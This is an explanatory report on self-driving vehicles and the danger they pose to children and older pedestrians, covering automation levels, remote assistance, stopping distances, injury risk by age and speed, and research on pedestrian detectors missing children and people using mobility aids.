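# Self-driving vehicles and bystanders: the risks to children and older adults, and the case for human oversight when the system fails

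## What is a self-driving vehicle, and who can take control of it?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer does some or all of the driving. People use the phrase both for a taxi with nobody at the wheel and for a private car whose owner must watch the road the whole way, though the two differ most when something goes wrong. Because the phrase is so loose, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vehicle engineers' standard on the subject, avoids it. The standard uses "automated driving system" for the hardware and software that do all of the driving while switched on, usually within conditions chosen by the designers, such as one mapped part of a city or fair weather.

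Under the standard, driving includes steering, accelerating and braking, as well as watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination, so a passenger who types an address into an app is not driving.

### One trip through the system

A driverless taxi run by Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that leads the business in the United States, might be driving down a residential street to pick up a passenger. Cars are parked on both sides, and a woman with a shopping trolley is standing at the kerb.

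A self-driving vehicle first senses its surroundings, using cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and detail. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves, which makes it good at measuring speed. According to Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*, the cameras on its fifth-generation cars can pick out pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away, while radar helps in rain, fog and snow. The sensors overlap deliberately so that lidar and radar can fill in when something limits a camera's view, as Waymo (2026) explained when it introduced the sixth generation.

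Developers have argued for years over whether cameras alone would be enough. In August, Waymo (2026) said that more than 200 million miles of its own driving had settled the question, and that safe driverless service at scale needs all three sensors. Those miles are good evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence that all three are necessary, since none of them were driven with cameras alone.

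The software sorts the sensor readings into objects, such as a parked van or a woman with a trolley, and predicts where each might go in the next few seconds. The woman, for example, may wait or step out. According to Waymo, the software then uses the map, the objects and the predictions to work out the car's trajectory, speed, lane and steering. It sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor, and repeats the cycle many times a second.

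A single program can perform all of these stages. The slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) show one large model that takes in camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, predictions and driving actions. The later stages still depend on the earlier ones. If the software never detects the woman at the kerb, the car will not slow down for her, and no warning will sound because nothing in the car has broken. By contrast, the computer can often detect that a camera has failed.

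### Who must act when something goes wrong?

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. The levels matter to pedestrians mainly because they determine who has to act when the system meets something it cannot handle.

Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat has to act. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but it can recognise only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver must watch constantly and step in at once when needed. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE International's standard, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Despite its name, Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving is the best-known example of a Level 2 system. Such systems are often called driver assistance, but SAE uses that term for Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving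 automation".

At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over after a warning, and the system should keep driving for at least several seconds to give them time. At Level 4, the person does not have to take over. If the trip cannot safely continue, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road an ordinary driver could manage.

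| Arrangement | Who watches the road? | Who must act when the system cannot cope? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | The driver | The driver, immediately |
| Level 3 car | The system | The person in the driver's seat, after a warning |
| Test car with a safety driver (Level 4 design) | The system and the safety driver | The safety driver, if the system does not |
| Driverless vehicle (Level 4) | The system | The system |

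A company that is still developing a Level 4 system puts a safety driver at the wheel to intervene, so from the roadside the test car looks just like a Level 2 car. SAE International nevertheless classes it as Level 4, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. According to the SAE standard, no set of tests can conclusively verify a level. "Level 4" therefore means that the maker intends the system to handle its own failures, but it is no guarantee to a pedestrian that the system does so well.

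A person can also hold a role without performing its duties. A driver who has stopped paying attention to the road, for example, is still the driver. This matters to anyone who relies on a monitoring driver, the general term for a person in the vehicle whose task is to watch the system and take control. Company safety drivers and owners of cars with driver assistance are both monitoring drivers.

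A passenger in a driverless vehicle is not its driver, even when sitting behind the steering wheel. The passenger may ask the system to switch off, but SAE International's standard allows a Level 4 system to delay its response. Designers may also prevent the passenger from taking over at all "in order to reduce crash risk", so the standard already recognizes that a person who grabs the wheel could make things worse.

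A person can take manual control of a Waymo car, but not quickly. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move one. He took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the system and drive the car to a nearby parking garage. That is fast enough to clear a blocked street, but too slow to protect a pedestrian two seconds ahead of the car.

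### Help from a distance

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ people who can help remotely, and what those people can do varies a good deal. SAE International discourages the word "control" here because it means different things to engineers, lawyers and the public. For the safety of people on the street, the sense that matters is who can steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle, and how soon.

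In remote assistance, a person outside the vehicle sends it information or advice, but the system still does the driving. In the standard's example, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to go ahead.

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. The standard's example is a delivery vehicle on a closed campus that develops a fault and parks at the side of the road. A remote driver then brings it back to its depot over a wireless link.

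Waymo relies on remote assistance. According to Waymo (2024), its staff can go as far as proposing a path around an obstruction, but the software evaluates the proposal and may stop the car anyway. If the car then cannot resume, a roadside crew may have to fetch it. The company told Senator Ed Markey that it has not used remote driving. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that, in the closest procedure, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, and that Waymo had used this only in training.

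A January 2026 crash gives one example of what remote assistants do. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US federal crash investigator.

Whether anyone can take control of a driverless vehicle depends partly on which company runs it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, takes the same position as Waymo. In a reply that Senator Ed Markey's office released, the company wrote that its specialists give the truck information or advice and do not operate it. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese services Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide have remote operators who can drive the vehicles. It also reports that Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin has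 staff who monitor the fleet and intervene when a car gets stuck, though it calls the details opaque.

### Where driverless vehicles run

The companies that replied to Markey's enquiries make up a rough list of the American industry. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* names them as Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. They are at very different stages, and Waymo is well ahead.

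In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in Denver. In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

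Waymo's whole fleet came to roughly 4,000 cars in October. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the plans who say the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo itself reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix. In California alone, its cars completed some 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state regulator data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

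According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time in February, when the fleet numbered 3,000. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. This ratio is workable because the assistants deal with particular problems as they arise and don't have to watch each car continuously. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September in which the remote team helped a car, or roughly one for every 200 miles driven.

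### The people outside the vehicle

A bystander is anyone on or near the road whom the vehicle could harm but who has no part in its trip. Many bystanders are also vulnerable road users, people without a vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. The two groups are not identical, since the driver of a nearby car is a bystander but has a car body and an airbag for protection. A robotaxi passenger becomes a vulnerable road user when they step out at the kerb.

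Bystanders are exposed to the risk without choosing it or getting a ride. Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access before Waymo opened in its three September cities, Compton notes, but people walking along the same streets were given no such choice. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard, so nobody inside could have braked.

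The argument should not rest too heavily on consent alone, because pedestrians never agreed to share the street with human drivers either, and some of those drivers are drunk or looking at a phone. But a human driver is another person, who may see a raised hand and stop. In a driverless vehicle, the sensors and software have to recognize the gesture. SAE International states that a person who only creates conditions for the system to sense, such as a police officer calling out instructions over a loudspeaker, is not driving the vehicle, even remotely, and a bystander has no more control than that officer.

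This dependence on a machine leads to a common-sense argument against vehicles with nobody at the wheel. Computers fail, and if nobody can take control when one does, the crash cannot be prevented.

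## Why are children and older adults at greater risk from any car?

No driver, human or computer, can avoid every crash, because a moving car needs distance to stop. When a person steps out within that distance, even a fully attentive driver with good brakes can only reduce the speed of the impact. The harm then depends on that speed, the shape of the car and the body of the person it hits.

### The room a car needs to stop

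A car covers its stopping distance in two stages. It keeps its speed while the driver notices the hazard and reacts, and then it slows under braking:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the car's speed in metres per second when the hazard appears, t is the reaction time in seconds, and a is the deceleration, or how much speed the car loses in each second of braking. The distance travelled during the reaction time (vt) is proportional to speed, but the braking distance (v²/2a) is proportional to the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance to brake.

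If the person is closer than the stopping distance, the car reaches them at this speed:

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

In this second formula, d is the distance to the person, and d − vt is the distance left for braking once the driver has reacted. If no distance is left, the formula no longer applies and the car hits the person without having slowed. If the quantity under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

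Suppose a person steps out 15 metres ahead of a car on a dry road. The driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 6.7 m | 3.2 m | 9.9 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 11.2 m | 8.9 m | 20.1 m | 19 mph |
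| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 15.6 m | 17.5 m | 33.1 m | 35 mph |

At 35 mph the car hits the person before the brakes take effect. A driver who reacted faster, braking after half a second, would stop from 25 mph in 14.5 metres, just short of the person, but from 35 mph would still hit them at about 27 mph. A driver travelling at 25 mph who took a second and a half to brake would hit the person at full speed. A computer could do better than a human driver here, provided it detects the pedestrian at once. On a wet road, both would need more distance to brake.

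### Injury risk by speed and age

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides the most recent American estimates of a pedestrian's risk of injury when hit by a vehicle. It covers 202 crashes in Michigan, California, New Jersey and Texas in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. Investigators had estimated each impact speed from evidence such as skid marks, how far the pedestrian was thrown, or the vehicle's data recorder. Crash databases overrepresent severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller weighted their data to match national injury figures.

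The risk of serious injury or death reached 10% at 15 mph and 50% at 30 mph. "Serious" here means a score of at least three on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from one to six. Monfort and Mueller also published their formula, which takes in the pedestrian's age and the height of the vehicle's front. For a car of median height, it gives roughly these risks:

| Impact speed | Serious injury or death, age 30 | Serious injury or death, age 70 |
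|---|---|---|
| 19 mph | 11% | 28% |
| 25 mph | 20% | 44% |
| 35 mph | 43% | 71% |

The 19 mph impact in the worked example would seriously injure or kill about one 30-year-old in nine, but more than one 70-year-old in four. The size of this age gap is uncertain. Each added year multiplied the odds of serious injury by 1.03 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.06). Over 40 years, the odds would rise by half at the low end of that range and tenfold at the high end.

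*Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) found a similar pattern in an earlier and larger sample, using investigators' records of 422 pedestrians aged 15 and over who were struck by vehicles in six American cities between 1994 and 1998. At 25 mph, about 30% suffered severe injuries (an injury score of four or more, or death) and 12% died. At 40 mph, those figures were 79% and 45%. A 70-year-old had about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old struck 10.4 mph faster, with a confidence interval of 5.4 to 15.4 mph.

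Researchers disagree more about the absolute risk of death. Tefft found that it reached 10% at 23 mph, while Monfort and Mueller found that it did so at 31 mph. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, pooled 20 studies and estimated the risk at 5% at 19 mph, 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 37 mph. But only five of the studies corrected for the surplus of severe cases in their data, and the pooled results showed signs of publication bias, so these estimates may overstate the risk at lower speeds.

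How sharply the risk of death rises with impact speed is better established. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* found that, in French national data, the risk doubled between 30 and 40 km/h (19 and 25 mph) and rose sixfold between 30 and 50 km/h (31 mph). The risk was much higher at every speed for people over 75.

A low speed limit reduces the danger but does not remove it. *Is 30 km/h a 'safe' speed?* (2015) found that more than 30% of crashes that severely injured a pedestrian happened where traffic averaged less than 35 km/h (22 mph). The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) accepts at most a 10% risk of serious injury, so it recommends a maximum of 10 mph on British roads where people outside cars are numerous or especially vulnerable.

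### Why an older body fares worse

People lose bone strength as they age, so the same impact is more likely to break a bone. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, researchers drove a service robot into an adult crash-test dummy. At 6.9 mph, little more than jogging pace, the forces on the lower leg implied a 33% chance of a broken shin. The researchers add that the risk of fracture is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70.

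Older people can also die of injuries that a younger person would survive. In *Road Traffic Crashes in Europe Involving Older Car Occupants, Older Pedestrians*, Wisch, Lerner and colleagues cite earlier research which found that older patients may die after a crash from only a few broken ribs. They also compared European crash and hospital records for people aged 65 and over with those for people aged 25 to 64, and found that older pedestrians most need protection for the legs, head and chest.

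Recovery is also harder for older pedestrians. *When Pedestrian Crossings Become Danger Zones* (Pavol, Topalis and colleagues, 2025), a study of patients at a hospital in Bern, attributes their longer hospital stays and higher mortality to gradual physical decline and illnesses they already had.

A group's pedestrian death rate depends on how much its members walk and how often they are hit, as well as on their frailty. *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates* separated these factors and found that older people's higher death rate was strongly linked to their likelihood of dying once struck. Its estimate of exposure to traffic on foot also rose from age 45 onward, but exposure is hard to measure, and the study reports this result as less certain.

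### A child and the front of a car

Both American risk curves leave out children. Tefft had records of 126 children under 15, but only five had died, too few to analyse. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 because a child's height changes how the vehicle hits them.

The leading edge of the hood, where the front of the vehicle turns into the top, measured 75 cm above the ground on the median car and 109 cm on the median pickup. A typical five-year-old is about 110 cm tall, so the edge of the car's hood would meet that child at the chest, and the pickup's would be level with the top of the child's head.

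How a pedestrian moves after being hit depends on where the vehicle strikes relative to the body's centre of gravity. A low front hits an adult's legs, and the upper body swings down onto the hood. A front that strikes above the centre of gravity pushes the person forward onto the road, where the vehicle may then run over them. A small child's centre of gravity is low enough that even an ordinary car can do this.

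The death figures fit this account. *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more severe injuries* (Robinson, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) pooled 24 studies of pedestrians and cyclists. The odds of death were 44% higher for adults and 82% higher for children when they were hit by an SUV or light truck rather than a passenger car, though the adult figure includes some studies that mixed all ages. *Young children 'twice as likely to die if hit by SUV'* (Carey, 2025) puts the increase at 130% for children under ten. Most of the comparisons did not adjust for other differences between crashes, so part of the gap could come from where and how people drive larger vehicles.

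Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, matched 3,375 American crashes to the dimensions of the vehicles involved and controlled for factors including speed, lighting and the pedestrian's age. Each extra 10 cm of front height was associated with a 22% higher risk of death. Robinson and colleagues report that the increase was 21% for adults and 81% for children.

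A car's weight matters less than many people assume. Tyndall gives a simplified example in which a 2,000 kg object moving at 45 mph hits a stationary 70 kg object and sends it off at 87 mph. Adding 1,000 kg to the heavier object raises that speed to only 88 mph, because the heavier object already weighs far more than a person.

Evidence on children's overall vulnerability is thinner than evidence on older adults. The best sample here comes from *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study on Waymo's website by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues. It covers 3,112 pedestrians hit by passenger vehicles in Germany between 1999 and 2021. Children were at higher risk of injury than young adults, but the oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury.

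### How children behave near traffic

A child crossing a road has to judge when an approaching car will arrive. One cue is looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in the eye. For a car of width W that is T seconds away and moving at speed v, the image grows at a rate of roughly W/(vT²). A faster car that will arrive at the same moment is farther away, so its image grows more slowly and it looks more nearly stationary, even though it is more dangerous.

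Wann, Poulter and Purcell (2011), in *Reduced Sensitivity to Visual Looming*, measured how much growth in a car's image people of different ages could detect. For a car five seconds away, adults could make reliable judgements at speeds up to about 50 mph, but primary school children's judgements became unreliable above about 20 mph.

Children also time their movements less well than adults. In *Changes in Perception–Action Tuning Over Long Time Scales* (O'Neal et al., 2018), children and adults walked across a simulated lane of traffic moving at 25 mph. Virtual cars hit six-year-olds on 8% of crossings, eight-year-olds on 6%, ten-year-olds on 5% and twelve-year-olds on 2%, but hit no fourteen-year-olds or adults. The younger children accepted smaller gaps and were slower to step off once a gap opened. Pedestrians are hit far less often in real life, so the rates themselves do not apply to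 real streets, but the steady improvement with age probably does.

In both experiments, the children's task was to watch the cars. A child chasing a ball may not look at all, and parked cars can hide a child shorter than they are. Suppose a child runs at 3 metres per second from between two parked cars, one metre from the path of a moving car. The child reaches that path in a third of a second. A car at 25 mph travels 3.7 metres in that time, so even a driver who reacted that quickly would have no room left to brake.

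In that case, it helps if the car has already slowed down because the street is narrow, a school is nearby or parked cars block the view. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, a child ran out from behind a stopped SUV.

### How older adults cross the road

*Assessing the Role of Intersection Proximity in Pedestrian Crashes* (2026) describes older pedestrians as more willing than others to wait at crossings and obey the rules. In the crash records it covers, the combination of pedestrians over 64, careless drivers and speed limits of 40 to 45 mph away from intersections appeared almost four times as often as it would by chance. The study suggests that such roads have few crosswalks, so people who find walking difficult cross where they are instead of making a long detour.

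Older adults also spend longer in the road. *Most older pedestrians are unable to cross the road in time* (Asher and colleagues, 2012) used walking tests from a national health survey in England. Men aged 65 and over averaged 0.9 metres per second and women 0.8, while British crossing signals assumed 1.2. At that assumed speed, a signal on a road 14 metres wide allows just under 12 seconds. A woman walking at 0.8 metres per second would still be almost 5 metres from the kerb when the time ran out, and would need another 6 seconds to reach it. A car at 25 mph covers 65 metres in that time. If a driver sets off as soon as the light turns green, without checking that the crossing is clear, anyone still on it is therefore most likely to be old or disabled.

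Older people may also misjudge gaps in traffic. *Qualitative Field Observation of Pedestrian Injury Hotspots* cites research by Dommes and colleagues, who concluded that older pedestrians may overestimate their walking speed and misjudge when a car will arrive. Judging gaps is hardest on two-way streets with fast traffic, where a person must track cars from both directions. Other studies found that older pedestrians are more cautious than average, so age alone does not reliably predict how a person will cross.

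An older person may also fall while crossing and be slow to get up. The risk curves are of little use here because the crash records Tefft used left out anyone who was sitting or lying in the road. A person on the ground is below the hood and bumper, so the main danger is the vehicle's underside and wheels. In the German crashes Schubert and colleagues studied, the underside caused 6% of pedestrians' worst injuries in crashes with passenger cars and 20% in crashes with heavy trucks or buses. A driver also has to recognise a low, still shape as a person.

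### Pedestrian deaths by age

In the United States, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. That was 3.9% fewer than in 2023. Preliminary figures reported by GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices, suggest a further fall in 2025.

The last column below divides deaths by all casualties, meaning deaths plus NHTSA's estimate of the number injured.

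| Age | Deaths, 2024 | Deaths per 100,000 people | Share of casualties who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 56 | 0.30 | 7% |
| 5–9 | 48 | 0.24 | 3% |
| 10–14 | 68 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 40–44 | 699 | 3.12 | 11% |
| 65–69 | 527 | 2.70 | 11% |
| 70–74 | 383 | 2.40 | 14% |
| 75–79 | 276 | 2.30 | 13% |
| 80 and over | 349 | 2.54 | 20% |
| All ages | 7,080 | 2.08 | 9% |

At least in the United States, most of these deaths were among people aged 15 to 64. Children aged 14 and under made up about 18% of the population but only 2% of the pedestrians who died. People aged 65 and over made up 18% of the population and accounted for 1,535 deaths, or 22% of the total. The highest death rate per head was among people aged 40 to 44.

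Much of this pattern reflects when and where people walk. Three quarters of the deaths happened in the dark, when few young children are out. Alcohol also plays a part. Of the pedestrians who died, 30% of those aged 45 to 54 were over the usual legal limit for driving, compared with 8% of those aged 85 and over. Age has a clearer effect on whether people survive a crash. One in five casualties aged 80 or over died, more than twice the share for all ages.

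The low figures for children are harder to interpret. Children may mostly be hit on slower streets, and many parents keep them away from fast roads. The low figures are therefore not evidence that a child in front of a car is safer than an adult. Among casualties under five, 7% died, a much higher share than among older children.

In Hong Kong, 26 of the 42 pedestrians who died in 2024 were 65 or over, according to the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Pedestrian fatalities by age group 2024*. People that age accounted for 62% of the deaths but made up only 23% of the population. Only one of the dead was under 15. The death rate for people aged 70 to 74 was about 2.5 per 100,000, close to the American rate for the same ages, although Hong Kong's rate for all ages was little more than a quarter of the American one. Because only 11 people in that age group died, its rate could change a good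 deal from year to year.

The American count also leaves out some of the people most at risk. NHTSA does not class wheelchair users or babies in strollers as pedestrians, and it excludes crashes on private property such as driveways, where a reversing car can hit a toddler the driver cannot see.

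## Do self-driving vehicles detect and predict children and older people reliably?

Research detectors, which are programs that find people in camera images, miss children more often than adults. There is much less evidence on older people. Most of the published evidence comes from these research programs because outsiders cannot easily test the detection software in commercial fleets, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to commercial vehicles.

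### How a detector finds a person

A detector takes in an image and returns a set of rectangular boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It learns from thousands of images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. Developers then set a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A low threshold retains more of the boxes that correctly mark people, but also more false alarms, such as a signpost labelled as a person. If the car brakes hard for a false alarm, it endangers the traffic behind it.

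The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many pedestrians a detector misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors at four thresholds on street images from 31 European cities. CSP missed 13% of pedestrians when it kept every box and 52% at a threshold of 0.75, while Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose only from 1% to 11%.

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the ones people drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area the two cover, and usually count the person as found if the result is at least a half. The miss rate is the share of people not found:

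miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed)

Under this rule, the same error in a box's position is more likely to make a person count as missed if they look small. Suppose an adult's box is 100 pixels tall and 40 wide, and the detector draws a box of the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 60%, so the adult counts as found. For a child whose box is half as tall and half as wide, the same 10-pixel error leaves an overlap of 33%, which counts as a miss. The detector therefore did draw boxes for some of the people counted as missed, and a car might still have braked for them.

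### Miss rates for children and adults

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison by age. It tested eight widely studied detectors on four sets of images from car-mounted cameras in Europe and the United States. Two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult by appearance, and a third settled disagreements. The labelled set included 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible.

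| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Children's rate as a multiple of adults' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 1.8 |

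The detectors' miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Li and colleagues write this as "20.14% higher", which could be misread as the relative difference, which was 85%. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and image set, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

The detectors that were best at finding adults were also best at finding children, so a developer would not have to trade one group's safety for the other's. But these detectors also had the widest relative gaps between adults and children. Faster RCNN missed 1 in 19 adults and 1 in 4 children.

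The average miss rate rose from 19% by day to 38% at night for adults, and from 41% to 63% for children. The night figure for children is rough because few children appear in the night images. Li and colleagues also tested whether the gap between adults and children arose because the sample contained more adults. They randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap hardly changed.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had earlier found the same pattern with older methods. Brandão added age labels to a standard set of photographs and used them to score 33 detection methods. Of these, 27 missed children at a higher rate than adults, including all 24 of the best performers. The average gap was about four percentage points, or seven among the best 24. Brandão reports the average as 0.04 "percentage points", but the miss rates are on a scale from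 0 to 1. This evidence is weaker than that of Li and colleagues because only about 40 of the 589 people were children, one person did all the labelling, and the photographs did not show driving situations.

### Why detectors miss children

Brandão suggests three causes. Few children appear in the images used to train detectors, partly because they are in school when researchers collect pictures. Children also look smaller, and their outlines vary more because they run, play and bend down.

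The effect of size is easy to calculate. A person's height in an image is

h = kH/D

where h is the height in pixels, H is the person's real height, D is their distance from the camera, and k depends on the lens and sensor. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *LYNRED Mobility Dataset*, worked this out for two infrared cameras on a test car. On one, an adult 1.75 metres tall and 50 metres away is 28.8 pixels high, and a child one metre tall is 16.5. The second camera gives 40.8 and 23.3 pixels.

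On the first camera, the child does not reach 28.8 pixels until the car is 29 metres away. A car at 25 mph takes almost two seconds to cover the difference in distance. A sharper camera puts more pixels on both people, but the child still has to be much closer than the adult to appear the same size.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children look smaller in the image. Both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. But the study did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so its data cannot separate size from the other possible causes. Brandão reduced the effect of size by using only people fairly near the camera, and the gap between children and adults remained. Size could still contribute to that gap, because a nearby child looks smaller than a nearby adult.

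Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested how posture affects detection in a much larger sample, of almost 195,000 pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs straight and together than for people with a bent knee or their legs apart. It was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as people crossing in front of a car usually are, than for people seen from behind.

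Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall to see whether size explained these gaps. Every gap kept its direction and most barely changed, so posture matters even among people who appear large in the image. The study did not record age, but it casts some doubt on the idea that detectors miss children because they run, since a running child has bent knees and legs apart, which made detection easier. Crouching and sitting could still make children harder to detect.

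Objects blocking the view of a person affected detection more than the person's posture did. When an object hid a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, the average miss rate rose by 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide all of a small child except the head.

### Older people and people with mobility aids

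These studies give no comparable miss rates for older pedestrians. Li and colleagues did not label old age separately because annotators cannot judge it consistently from a car's camera images, so a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old both count as adults. Many older people may be as easy to detect as anyone else. Difficulties are more likely to come from a stooped posture, a wheelchair, or a walking frame that covers part of the legs.

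The best evidence on mobility aids comes from *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026). They filmed volunteers with canes, walking frames and wheelchairs in a Montreal car park, then trained and tested seven detectors on the footage. They mainly measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more people of a given type with fewer false alarms and wrong labels. The best scores were 72 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 52 for people walking with frames, 44 for people with no aid and only 14 for people with canes.

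The low score for canes overstates the danger to their users. A cane is thin, and the detectors often labelled the person using it as an ordinary pedestrian, for whom a car should brake anyway. The high score for wheelchairs may be inflated, because the detectors had trained on footage of the same few wheelchairs. The volunteers were graduate students acting the part, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole, so the results are weak evidence of how well a car would detect an older person.

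Liu and colleagues knew of no other public collection of real outdoor images that covered such a range of mobility aids. One earlier collection has more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but they were taken in hospitals and other indoor settings. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that this limits the collection's use on streets. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) write that existing collections record only that a wheelchair is present, although wheelchairs differ widely in shape. Newer collections do not always provide more detail. For example, in *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) published images of some 17,000 pedestrians in Gothenburg but gave them all the same label.

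There is even less evidence about people who have fallen. None of these studies reports a miss rate for someone lying in the road. Detectors have mostly learned from tall, narrow bounding boxes, and the box around a person lying down would be wide and low.

### Would a commercial vehicle do better?

Waymo's cars probably detect pedestrians more reliably than the detectors Li and colleagues tested. The study ran eight detectors, all from 2021 or earlier, on single camera images. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, and a moving car gets many chances to notice the same person. Brandão raises both points as limits on his own results.

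A detector gets repeated chances to spot a child, but its misses are not independent, because the parked car or poor light that caused the first is usually still there for the second. If they were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of images would have less than a one in 3,000 chance of missing the child ten times in a row, which takes one second at ten images a second. Even a short delay can be serious. In the earlier example of a person 15 metres ahead of a car at 25 mph, half a second made the difference between stopping just short and hitting the person at 19 mph.

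Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, tested whether adding lidar would make detection of children as reliable as detection of adults. Lidar returns few points from a small body, while a camera is better at showing what an object is. Their best combination of the two had an average precision of 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children, and only 1.5 for children more than 30 metres away.

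Much of the difficulty lies in telling a child from an adult, since a small child nearby can look like a tall adult farther off. These figures therefore do not mean that the combined system failed to notice two thirds of the children. When Ma and colleagues ignored such confusions within the pedestrian group, a detector using lidar alone located 95.5% of pedestrians. But most of those pedestrians were adults, so the overall figure could be high even if the detector did poorly on children. A more lenient version of the average precision score, which does not penalise the detector for labelling an adult as a child, raised the children's result only to 44.7. It still counts a child as missed if the detector labelled that child only as an adult.

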